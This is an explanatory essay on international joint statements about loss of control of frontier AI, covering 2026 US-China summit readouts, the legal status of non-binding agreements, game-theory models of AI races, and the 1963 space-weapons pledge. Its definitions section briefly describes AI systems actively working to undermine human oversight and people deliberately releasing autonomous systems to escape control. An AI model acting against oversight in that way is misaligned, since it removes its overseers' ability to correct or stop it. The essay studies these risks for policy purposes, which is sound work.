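# International joint statements on loss of control of frontier AI and their effect on negotiating positions

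## What a joint statement on loss of control is

A joint statement on loss of control is a text in which two or more governments declare, in agreed wording, that people must remain able to oversee, correct and stop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The statement creates no legal duty. Governments have issued similar texts about nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and treaties followed some of them. It is unclear whether those statements helped bring about the treaties, or whether one on AI could do the same.

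Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. The Chinese account also mentions keeping AI under human control. The American account lists as results a dialogue and a channel for warning of incidents, both labelled "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Judging whether the two governments agreed on anything about loss of control requires knowing what the phrase means and how much weight to give two separate accounts of a meeting.

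### Loss of control, misuse and weapons

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an advanced AI system. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes it in almost these words. In April 2026, the three Americans had urged Chinese researchers and officials to take the risk seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the scientific evidence, uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A chatbot that threatens its user falls well short of this definition because its operator can still switch it off.

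The same report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found that experts do not share one definition. Participants in unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University could not agree on one for their glossary either, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, held that AI capabilities were still insufficient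 for a full loss of control, but that evidence for the relevant capabilities was growing.

Loss of control is different from misuse, in which people do harm with an AI system that works as they wish, such as by committing fraud or a cyberattack. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the Safety Report puts malicious use in one category of risk and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. A government can act against misuse by watching users and restricting access, but to act against loss of control it has to ask something of developers, including those whose customers are all honest. Misuse is also easier to blame on a rival, because a warning about loss of control applies just as much to a government's own laboratories. In November 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using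 in cyberattacks.

Misuse and loss of control partly overlap. A person might instruct a system to escape oversight, out of malice or from a belief that AI should be free of restrictions, and the Safety Report lists this as a possible route to loss of control. The Singapore Consensus adds the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems. In these cases, misuse causes loss of control if no one can stop the system afterwards.

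Official texts also conflate loss of control with the question of who decides on the use of weapons. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a rule about delegation, which a government follows by keeping a person in the chain of command, whatever its AI systems can do. It could follow the rule even while one of its companies lost control of a model unrelated to weapons. Letting an AI system decide on a launch would break the rule even if its operators could correct and stop it at any moment. War on the Rocks (2026) reads the Chinese sentence of September 2026 that AI must stay under human control as an echo of the 2024 wording. The wording is similar, but the 2026 sentence does not mention weapons.

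Arms control vocabulary adds to the confusion. Stix and colleagues found defence documents that use "loss of control" to mean that an adversary has seized a nuclear or autonomous weapon, and nuclear regulations that use it to mean that someone has lost a radioactive source. An arms control official and an AI researcher could therefore approve the same sentence about loss of control while having different events in mind.

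### From a remark to a treaty

Understandings between governments vary widely in strength, and the weakest is a spoken one that only one side reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* bases its account of the agreement on this one official's interview. The other government can easily let such a remark stand or contradict it later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent's version concerns the use of force, while Xinhua's is broad enough to include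 loss of control but doesn't define it.

A readout is one government's written account of a meeting. Where both governments publish one, an outsider can treat as agreed only what appears in both. In the passages from September 2026 that War on the Rocks quotes, both readouts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The incident channel appears only in the American passages, while human control and "misuse and abuse" appear only in the Chinese ones. It is also unclear whether the two sides agreed on a name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese readout kept to "AI".

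Such gaps between the two governments' accounts are common. According to the American readout of Joe Biden's 2023 summit with Xi, the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese statement, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed, only listed AI as an area for cooperation, alongside matters like counter-narcotics. In May 2026, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a result of that month's Trump-Xi summit, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no similar announcement from Washington at the time of writing.

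In a joint statement, governments agree on the wording and issue it together, so none can disown the words afterwards. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued one in Shenzhen the same day, though on other subjects. Published by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), it reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Governments can still give the agreed words different meanings. The United States and China both adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in May 2026, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that Washington wanted to make competition manageable while Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the whole relationship.

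A politically binding commitment is a government's public promise about its own conduct that creates no legal obligation. Many joint statements contain such a commitment, but many others express only a shared opinion, and the verbs usually show the difference. In the Shenzhen declaration, the sentence on nuclear war is an opinion. The three countries "plan to" increase supplies of petroleum products, which is an intention, and they "will conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks, which is a promise that others can check. "AI must remain under human control" is an opinion unless governments add who will do what.

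Commitments of this kind can be detailed and can last for decades. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two Cold War blocs undertook, among other things, to announce large military manoeuvres. Governments renegotiated and extended its military provisions as late as the Vienna Document of 2011. But governments can also drop such commitments easily. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, according to War on the Rocks.

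A treaty, the strongest form, sets binding obligations under international law. A state that breaks them owes the other parties a legal remedy. Arms control treaties normally come with verification, which lets each party check that the others comply.

### How lawyers tell a promise from a treaty

A politically binding commitment and a treaty can look much alike on paper, but they differ in what the governments intended. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, is drafting guidance on this distinction. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented five provisional conclusions in June 2026 in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. The conclusions describe a non-legally binding agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

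To classify a text, a lawyer first looks for a clause stating whether the participants mean to be bound. The committee regards a clause that disclaims legal force as "normally sufficient". Forteau (2025) had proposed in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* that an express statement should settle the matter. Some members objected that this would leave governments free to write what amount to obligations and then disclaim them, so the committee allowed for cases where the rest of the text contradicts the disclaimer. A clause on settling disputes, for example, could suggest that the text is binding. If the text does not state whether it is binding, the lawyer weighs all the indications together, including the circumstances in which the governments adopted it and how they behaved afterwards. The title does not determine the classification, and in *Somalia v. Kenya*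 the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a treaty.

Word choice is one indication of whether a statement is meant to be binding. By convention, treaties use "shall", "parties" and "enter into force", while governments that do not want to be bound write "will", "participants" and "intend". The Commission followed this convention in its own draft when it replaced "parties" with "participants". The Shenzhen declaration uses "will" and "plan to" but not "shall". Wording is not conclusive, however, and a single "shall" does not make a press statement a treaty. Fife notes that states may attach different meanings to the same term, and the Commission has left it to a later report to decide which indicators count and how much.

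Ratification is the other familiar marker of a binding agreement. A state ratifies a treaty when it confirms, after signing and usually after a vote in its legislature, that it accepts the treaty. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty in the constitutional sense, but can issue a joint statement without a vote. A clause that requires ratification is strong evidence that the governments meant to be bound. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that they did not, because some binding agreements take effect on signature.

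Non-binding agreements may still have legal effects, as an earlier paper for the International Law Commission points out. For instance, lawyers can use them to interpret a treaty between the same states.

Governments still often prefer the non-binding form because they can adopt it without legislative approval and revise it without reopening a treaty, though a government that changes its mind can also abandon it easily. AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, reports that the jurists working on the topic see the main difficulty as balancing legal certainty against the flexibility that makes these agreements attractive. The case for flexibility is stronger than usual for AI. A War on the Rocks article predicts that great powers will resist any constraint on a technology that changes so quickly and whose military value is so uncertain. It also argues that there has been little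 appetite for arms control treaties of any sort since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Three effects and how to see them

An unenforceable statement might still affect later negotiations, if only because a government faces some consequences for going back on what it has said publicly. Any such effect should appear in one of three places.

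A joint statement can establish a shared baseline, a proposition that both sides have publicly accepted and no longer dispute in later talks. The evidence for this is each government repeating the proposition in documents it writes alone. China already says in its own readouts that AI must stay under human control, so the same sentence in an American strategy paper would be stronger evidence. But two governments can repeat a phrase for years and mean different things by it, as the quarrel over "strategic stability" shows.

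Verification expectations are what each side assumes it will have to disclose or let others inspect. They have shifted when an official offers or asks for something specific, such as a list of incidents that governments must report or access to the results of safety tests. General praise of openness is weaker evidence of a shift. Before the September meeting, Bessent described the proposed incident channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency". War on the Rocks classifies the outcome as a confidence-building measure and notes that it includes no verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other without limiting their arms or technology.

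Willingness to negotiate means readiness to open talks, propose text and accept limits. A government's actions are better evidence of it than its statements. The clearest sign is that a government proposes a draft that would restrict its own AI development as well as its rival's. Agreeing to exchange views on risks is a much smaller step, and a government can take it to avoid a larger one.

The three need not move together. Two governments could agree for decades that a danger exists and never let an inspector through the door.

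Even where all the signs appear, the statement may not have caused any of them. Suppose a leader concludes, for military or economic reasons, that a limit on some technology would serve the country. The government says so in a joint statement first and signs a treaty two years later, because treaties take longer. The statement then seems to have led to the treaty, when an earlier change of policy led to both. Similarly, a run of incidents with AI agents, like those of 2026, might alarm two governments enough to produce first a declaration and then talks. Governments also choose what to make statements about, and they are likely to choose points on which they were about to agree anyway.

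Concluding from the lack of a treaty that a joint statement had no effect could also be a mistake. The statement may have narrowed the dispute, and a war or an election may have stopped further progress.

To distinguish between these explanations, it helps to know when each government's position changed and whether it had privately offered the same terms before the statement. A statement is more likely to have had influence if negotiators later cited it when their own side was reluctant, or if it still held after a change of leader removed the people who wanted it. For the Cold War cases, historians can look for this evidence in memoirs and declassified records. For Trump and Xi, only the readouts and interviews are available so far, though the two governments' next actions may add evidence.

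## How an unenforceable statement could change later bargaining

A joint statement on loss of control does not change either country's laboratories, chips or budgets. It can affect later bargaining only by changing what each government believes about the other, or by making it more damaging for a leader to go back on the statement. A simple game-theory model shows when either change would matter.

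### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 because it gains a lead, and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 1.

Let *c* stand for the expected harm from loss of control, which is the probability that it happens multiplied by how bad it would be. Both countries bear *c* whenever either of them races, because a system that nobody can stop would also harm the country that held back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this shared danger as the new feature of an AI race. Older arms races already carried the risks of being overtaken by a rival and of starting a war.

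One country's results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 − *c* |
| **Race** | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

If the rival races, racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *c*, because the country loses *c* either way. If the rival holds back, racing brings 4 − *c* and holding back brings 3. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does when *c* is below 1, and never worse when *c* is exactly 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did.

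When *c* is above 1, the better choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Holding back brings 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average and racing brings 3*p* + 1 − *c*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. At *c* = 2, a country needs to think its rival is more than 1/2 likely to hold back, and at *c* = 3, more than 1/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. It has two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both race. Even at *c* = 10, a country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too.

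An unenforceable statement changes none of these numbers, so it can help only if it reveals that both sides believe *c* is high. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 3 but sees only a 20% chance that Beijing will hold back, because it suspects that Beijing puts *c* below 1. Washington then races. If a statement convinces Washington that Beijing is worried too, and its estimate rises to 40%, holding back becomes the better choice. Beijing has to reach the same conclusion about Washington. One side revealing its fear isn't enough, because a rival that puts *c* at 0.5 will race anyway.

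Unlike the players in this game, real governments watch each other for years and can start racing again if the other side does, which makes holding back less dangerous. Inspection, which the game also leaves out, would have a similar effect. If a country that held back could catch a racing rival early enough to get a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, the required probability that the rival holds back would fall from 50% to a third at *c* = 2. The game also treats each country as one decision-maker, although companies build frontier AI in the United States. It omits third countries, the option of slowing down without stopping, and the risk of war. It also assumes that *c* is the same whether one country races or two. If a second racer raised *c* by more than 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

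### When a moratorium would serve a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. A frontrunner and a laggard compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each country either races or pauses. Racing improves its chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The harm to each country from a catastrophe is *C*, which can exceed 1. Unlike *c* in the simpler game, *C* is not already weighted by the probability of catastrophe. The last variable, technological uncertainty, determines how reliably the more capable country wins.

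Each country has two thresholds. Above the lower one it pauses if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it pauses even if its rival races. For two equally capable countries with *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the thresholds calculated from the model's formulas are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, and above 8.9 both pause without any assurance from each other. In between, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call this range the world of "Trust" and argue that diplomatic trust and signalling intentions decide the outcome there. A joint statement would be most useful in that range.

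The range depends on the other assumptions. With *W* at 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, since losing matters less. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. A large lead gives the two countries different thresholds. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* passes about 1, but the laggard joins only above about 3.7. Between those values, the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard would have a strong incentive to sign a declaration that encouraged the frontrunner to keep pausing.

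These results depend heavily on the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of AI researchers that the paper describes as subject to significant model uncertainty. At 5%, the lower threshold for equal countries rises from 1.6 to 2.9. A country that "pauses" can still win and collect the prize, so the pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. It might be harder to persuade countries to accept a real halt. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

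The cost that matters for policy is the one governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the founding of government safety institutes. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend in Washington is less steady than their account implies. Their model also gives both countries the same *C* and leaves differences in belief, which a joint statement would have to act on, to future work. According to their survey of the field, a 2026 model from RAND, an American research organisation, does account for beliefs about costs and timing, as well as for the returns that states earn during the race.

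In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that competitors who know more about each other's progress can be more likely to cause a disaster, because those who learn that the race is close cut corners on safety. A statement that led governments to reveal how capable their systems were, but not how safe, could therefore make a race more dangerous.

### Why words may reveal nothing

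Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests of whether a listener should believe a speaker who announces a plan. The announcement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want others to believe it only when the speaker really intends to carry it out.

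"We will hold back" fails both tests when *c* is below 1. When *c* is above 1, the statement is self-committing, because a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. But it isn't self-signalling. At *c* = 2, a country that secretly means to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and −1 if its rival races, so it too gains from being believed. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that in games like this an agreement to cooperate reveals nothing about what the players will do. On this view, the United States and China could both declare that AI must stay under human control and learn nothing about each other's plans.

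Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the argument's strength but suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. Experiments give each side some support. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim and found good coordination when players sent their message before choosing what to do. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, also found that talk moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. Governments in an AI race have such a preference, so the second result is more relevant, although the stakes in both experiments were far lower than in a race between great powers.

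Talk can also affect bargaining in a less obvious way. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two countries deciding whether to build new weapons, where each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. Nearly all the governments a country might have would prefer that neither country built, but a few would always build. Governments almost as aggressive build because they fear those few, less aggressive governments build because they in turn fear those governments, and under some conditions this continues until an arms race is certain.

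Each government now announces whether it is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to build weapons. The most aggressive governments call themselves doves to keep their rivals unarmed. Peaceful governments also call themselves doves, and mean it. Governments in between, which mainly want to match whatever their rival does, call themselves hawks. If both governments say they are hawks, each knows the other wants to match it, and neither builds. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both build. If both say they are doves, each knows the other is not a matching government, so the other is probably peaceful and not building is worth the risk. If aggressive governments are rare enough, these announcements reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero.

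This works only if governments with different plans choose different words, because a signature reveals nothing if every government would sign the same sentence. Almost any government could easily sign a general declaration that humans must control AI, so an outsider would learn more from the specific clauses that a government demanded or refused. Harsh words don't rule out a deal. Baliga and Sjöström count Ronald Reagan as a hawk because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", yet two years later he joined its leader in the Geneva statement of 1985. Their result doesn't extend to a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides are known to prefer racing and talk doesn't help. They also treat an arms control treaty that nobody can enforce as cheap talk, so making an AI agreement legally binding wouldn't by itself overcome this limit.

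### Promises that are costly to break

So far, this section has assumed that governments can break a statement without penalty. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a message costly. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Fearon concedes that the real world does not always follow this logic.

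A joint statement is mostly an attempt by leaders to tie their own hands by making it politically damaging to break their word. In the two-country game, suppose a leader who races after the rival has kept its word suffers a political loss *a*. The probability that the rival will hold back must then exceed only 1/(*c* + *a*), rather than 1/*c*, for holding back to be the better choice. With *c* at 2 and *a* at 0.5, this threshold falls from 50% to 40%. With *c* at 0.8, holding back could never be the better choice without the political loss, but with the same *a* it is better if the rival is more than 77% likely to hold back. The loss can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries hold back if they trust each other enough.

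But the penalty for breaking a promise may be small. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines promises by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could normally retaliate later, but a state with a decisive lead in AI might no longer care. Unless the penalty exceeds what even an aggressive government expects to gain, such a government could promise restraint, wait for its lead and then break its word. A promise might also not survive a change of administration, since the new one may want different things.

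Patell and Guest's case is harder than a mutual promise to keep AI under control, because a country that breaks such a promise endangers itself. Their case still shows why the audience matters. Fearon's audience costs come from domestic politics, and it is easier to see who would impose them in Washington than in Beijing. A private assurance between leaders carries even less of a penalty if broken, and Patell and Guest use it as a standard example of cheap talk. They still see some value in diplomacy, because repeated contact provides evidence about changing intentions and creates channels for negotiating stronger commitments.

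Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a similar view of treaties. He argues that if signatories cannot switch off each other's AI development, their main reason to comply is that a violation would damage their reputation, which matters most while the violator still gains from trading with the others. He adds that a strong belief in the danger can change what governments accept, and that fear of nuclear war helps explain why states agreed to inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. If he is right, a real change in how leaders judge loss of control would affect what verification they expect, regardless of the declaration's wording on inspections.

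### Being held to one's own words

A government's critics can also use a statement against it. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig calls the strategic use of shared principles in an argument "rhetorical action". His paper *The Community Trap* (2001) examines why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe although some members expected to lose by it. Those members had long described European integration as a project for all of the continent's democracies. Supporters of enlargement reminded them of this, and they could no longer object openly without the embarrassment of contradicting themselves. This was enough to make them agree, even if they had not changed their minds.

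In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), Daniel Thomas describes a related case, the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the text because it accepted Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange they agreed to human rights clauses that they did not expect to matter much. Dissidents in Moscow and elsewhere then formed groups to record violations, quoting the text their own governments had signed. Western diplomats raised these cases at follow-up meetings. Thomas argues that this pressure contributed to the fall of communism. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions also contributed, so it is hard to know how much of the effect was due to the Final Act.

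Both cases depended on people willing to quote the words and an audience that the government could not ignore. European Union members cared about their standing with each other, and the Helsinki process had regular review meetings. The United States and China share no such community. A declaration on AI would probably work more through domestic officials, such as a regulator in either country who wanted stricter testing and could cite the leader's signature. The text would have to be specific enough to rule out some conduct, because a laboratory could release almost any model and still claim that humans remained in control.

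### Non-binding texts as drafts of law

A statement may also supply the wording of a later treaty. Charles Lipson argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that the flexibility that draws governments to non-binding texts also makes those texts less reliable. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat softer agreements as useful in their own right when states are uncertain about a problem and reluctant to give up freedom of action. Such agreements let governments learn what a rule would involve and sometimes lead to harder law.

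In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what states should tell each other after a release of radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that September. The accident made governments willing, but the guidelines gave negotiators something to start from, which helps explain the speed. An agreed definition of a serious AI incident could also give later negotiators a starting point, even if it changed nobody's conduct when it was adopted.

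Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) separates an agreement's legal form from how much change it calls for and whether it includes monitoring. A non-binding pledge can call for more change than a treaty and include reviews that the treaty lacks, so Raustiala warns against assuming that a binding text is more serious. By this standard, a second AI declaration that added a reporting duty would be an advance on the first, even if both were non-binding.

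### How a statement can do harm

A leader who announces an agreement on AI gets credit for having acted, and pressure for slower and costlier measures, such as mandatory testing, may then fade. If it does, the statement has replaced a stronger measure, but this is a loss only if that measure was achievable. It is rarely possible to know whether it was, or whether the alternative was no agreement at all.

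False assurance does more direct damage. In the two-country game with *c* at 2, suppose a rival is 30% likely to hold back, but its reassurances raise the listener's estimate to 60%. The listener holds back and gets −0.5 on average, when racing would have averaged −0.1. Baliga and Sjöström give the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935 as an example. It limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and British leaders thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he did not intend to keep the agreement. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, described how Germany had kept its enemies in the dark until it was well armed. The danger is greater with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

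A government can also use a statement as leverage. If the other government wants the statement more, it can ask for something unrelated in return, such as looser export controls on chips, or threaten to suspend the talks that the statement created. Beijing suspended talks on other subjects in August 2022, when it halted climate talks with Washington and cancelled military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Each side therefore has a reason to hide how much it fears loss of control, but a statement is useful only if it reveals that fear.

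### The selection argument

States may sign only agreements to do what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this case about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many agreements are easy to keep because they require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat is stronger. A joint statement has no enforcement, so their argument implies that governments will use one to promise only what requires almost no change in their behavior.

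Scholars have tried to test this on treaties. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that states which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions were less likely to impose them. Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that those states had differed from the rest before they accepted the rule, which explained much of the apparent effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had been similar beforehand and still found an effect. The exchange suggests that prior differences between states that commit and states that don't are a serious problem for such studies, but it doesn't prove that commitments have no effect. The studies also covered a binding rule and many countries, whereas frontier AI has two main rivals and no similar pair to compare them with.

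Another reply accepts that signatories select themselves. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes between institutions that influence states by creating commitments and those that work as costly signals. The selection argument applies to commitments. If only governments that already fear loss of control would sign a demanding text, signing does not change a government's views, but it gives a rival valuable evidence of them. This reply fails if the text is so vague that every government would sign it.

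Whether a statement needs enforcement also depends on which game the countries are playing. If *c* is below 1, each country is tempted to race even when it trusts the other, and Downs and his co-authors are right that a statement without enforcement won't be enough. A country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat if *c* is above 1, so even a large change in behaviour could last without penalties. Much of the disagreement about joint statements on AI is therefore about how dangerous the two governments believe their own systems to be.

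## Two nuclear pledges that treaties followed, in 1963 and 1985

In two Cold War cases, a binding treaty followed an unenforceable pledge within a few years. The United States and the Soviet Union each declared in the autumn of 1963 that they would not station nuclear weapons in orbit, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1967. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won, and two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Enough of the archives is open to show roughly when each government changed its position. Both had done so before the 1963 pledge, but the 1985 case is harder to judge because the largest Soviet concessions came after the statement.

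### Why Kennedy settled for a declaration

In 1960 Dwight Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space. He insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, as Porteous (2025) recounts in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. The United States usually made this demand in arms control, and Moscow usually rejected it. Both governments also treated a ban in space as one part of general and complete disarmament, a goal so distant that neither had to plan for it. In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space without consulting Washington.

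In May, John F. Kennedy set up a secret committee to work out a position. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, reports that the committee first recommended opposing Green's ban because it did not provide for inspections. But the officials involved did not want inspections either. The committee included the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites and whose existence was secret. A foreign inspector who got close enough to an American spacecraft to look for a warhead could also have learned about the satellites. Inspections would also have been of limited use because, according to Porteous, existing instruments could not reliably detect a small warhead, and the United States could not find one that was already in orbit.

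Kennedy asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would police with its own intelligence. Its secretary, the State Department official Raymond Garthoff, replied that the committee had not fully examined the idea. Kennedy then wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a declaratory ban "might be in our interest" if nothing better was available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the ban would hamper American programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection and let Moscow develop an orbital weapon in secret. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

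Kennedy also faced protests around the world over Starfish Prime, a July 1962 test in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Buono argues that a ban on bombs in orbit appealed to Kennedy partly because it separated "aggressive" uses of space from merely military ones, so spy satellites would count as acceptable.

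The United States could accept a promise that nobody could check because breaking it would have brought little advantage. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly in September 1962 that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was "not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it was less accurate than a missile fired from the ground. The Americans therefore needed to detect only a violation large enough to matter. One of Kennedy's advisers thought there would be reason to worry if "100 to 500 objects" appeared in orbit. Trackers on the ground could count that many objects without knowing what was inside them.

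Gilpatric's speech was already a unilateral pledge. According to a National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) document, he said that an American commitment to orbital weapons would do the most to encourage a Soviet one, and said, "This we will not do." Kaysen's memo to the Secretary of State and other officials that autumn recorded Kennedy's approval of a separate arms control measure for space. On 17 October, the day after Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, an American arms control official raised the idea with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, who replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

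By the following summer, the Soviet position had changed, and Buono gives several reasons. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union also had useful spy satellites of its own by then, so it stopped objecting to American ones. Inspections remained an obstacle. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of a demand for them. Garthoff assured him that Washington would not make one, and later described the episode in *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space*. On 19 September Gromyko announced at the United Nations that his government was ready to agree to a ban, and Kennedy restated the American intention the next day.

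Each government therefore learned from the private conversation that the other would agree to a ban on terms acceptable to both. Theorists hope to find this kind of information in public statements, but here the public declarations served to confirm the bargain.

### Why they chose a resolution, and what it promised

American officials settled the form of the pledge at a meeting on 8 October 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Kennedy did not want an executive agreement, which is binding but does not need the Senate's approval, and that a General Assembly resolution "would avoid Congressional problems". The Senate had approved the test ban only two weeks earlier, by 80 votes to 19, after three weeks of hearings and debate. The officials also decided that the United States would make a statement to accompany the resolution, in place of the withdrawal clause a formal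 agreement would contain.

They also argued about wording. The American draft referred to "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", apparently because the Defense Department wanted to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Rusk said that unless they could answer yes to anyone who asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". The Joint Chiefs' representative gave way, and the final text used both terms.

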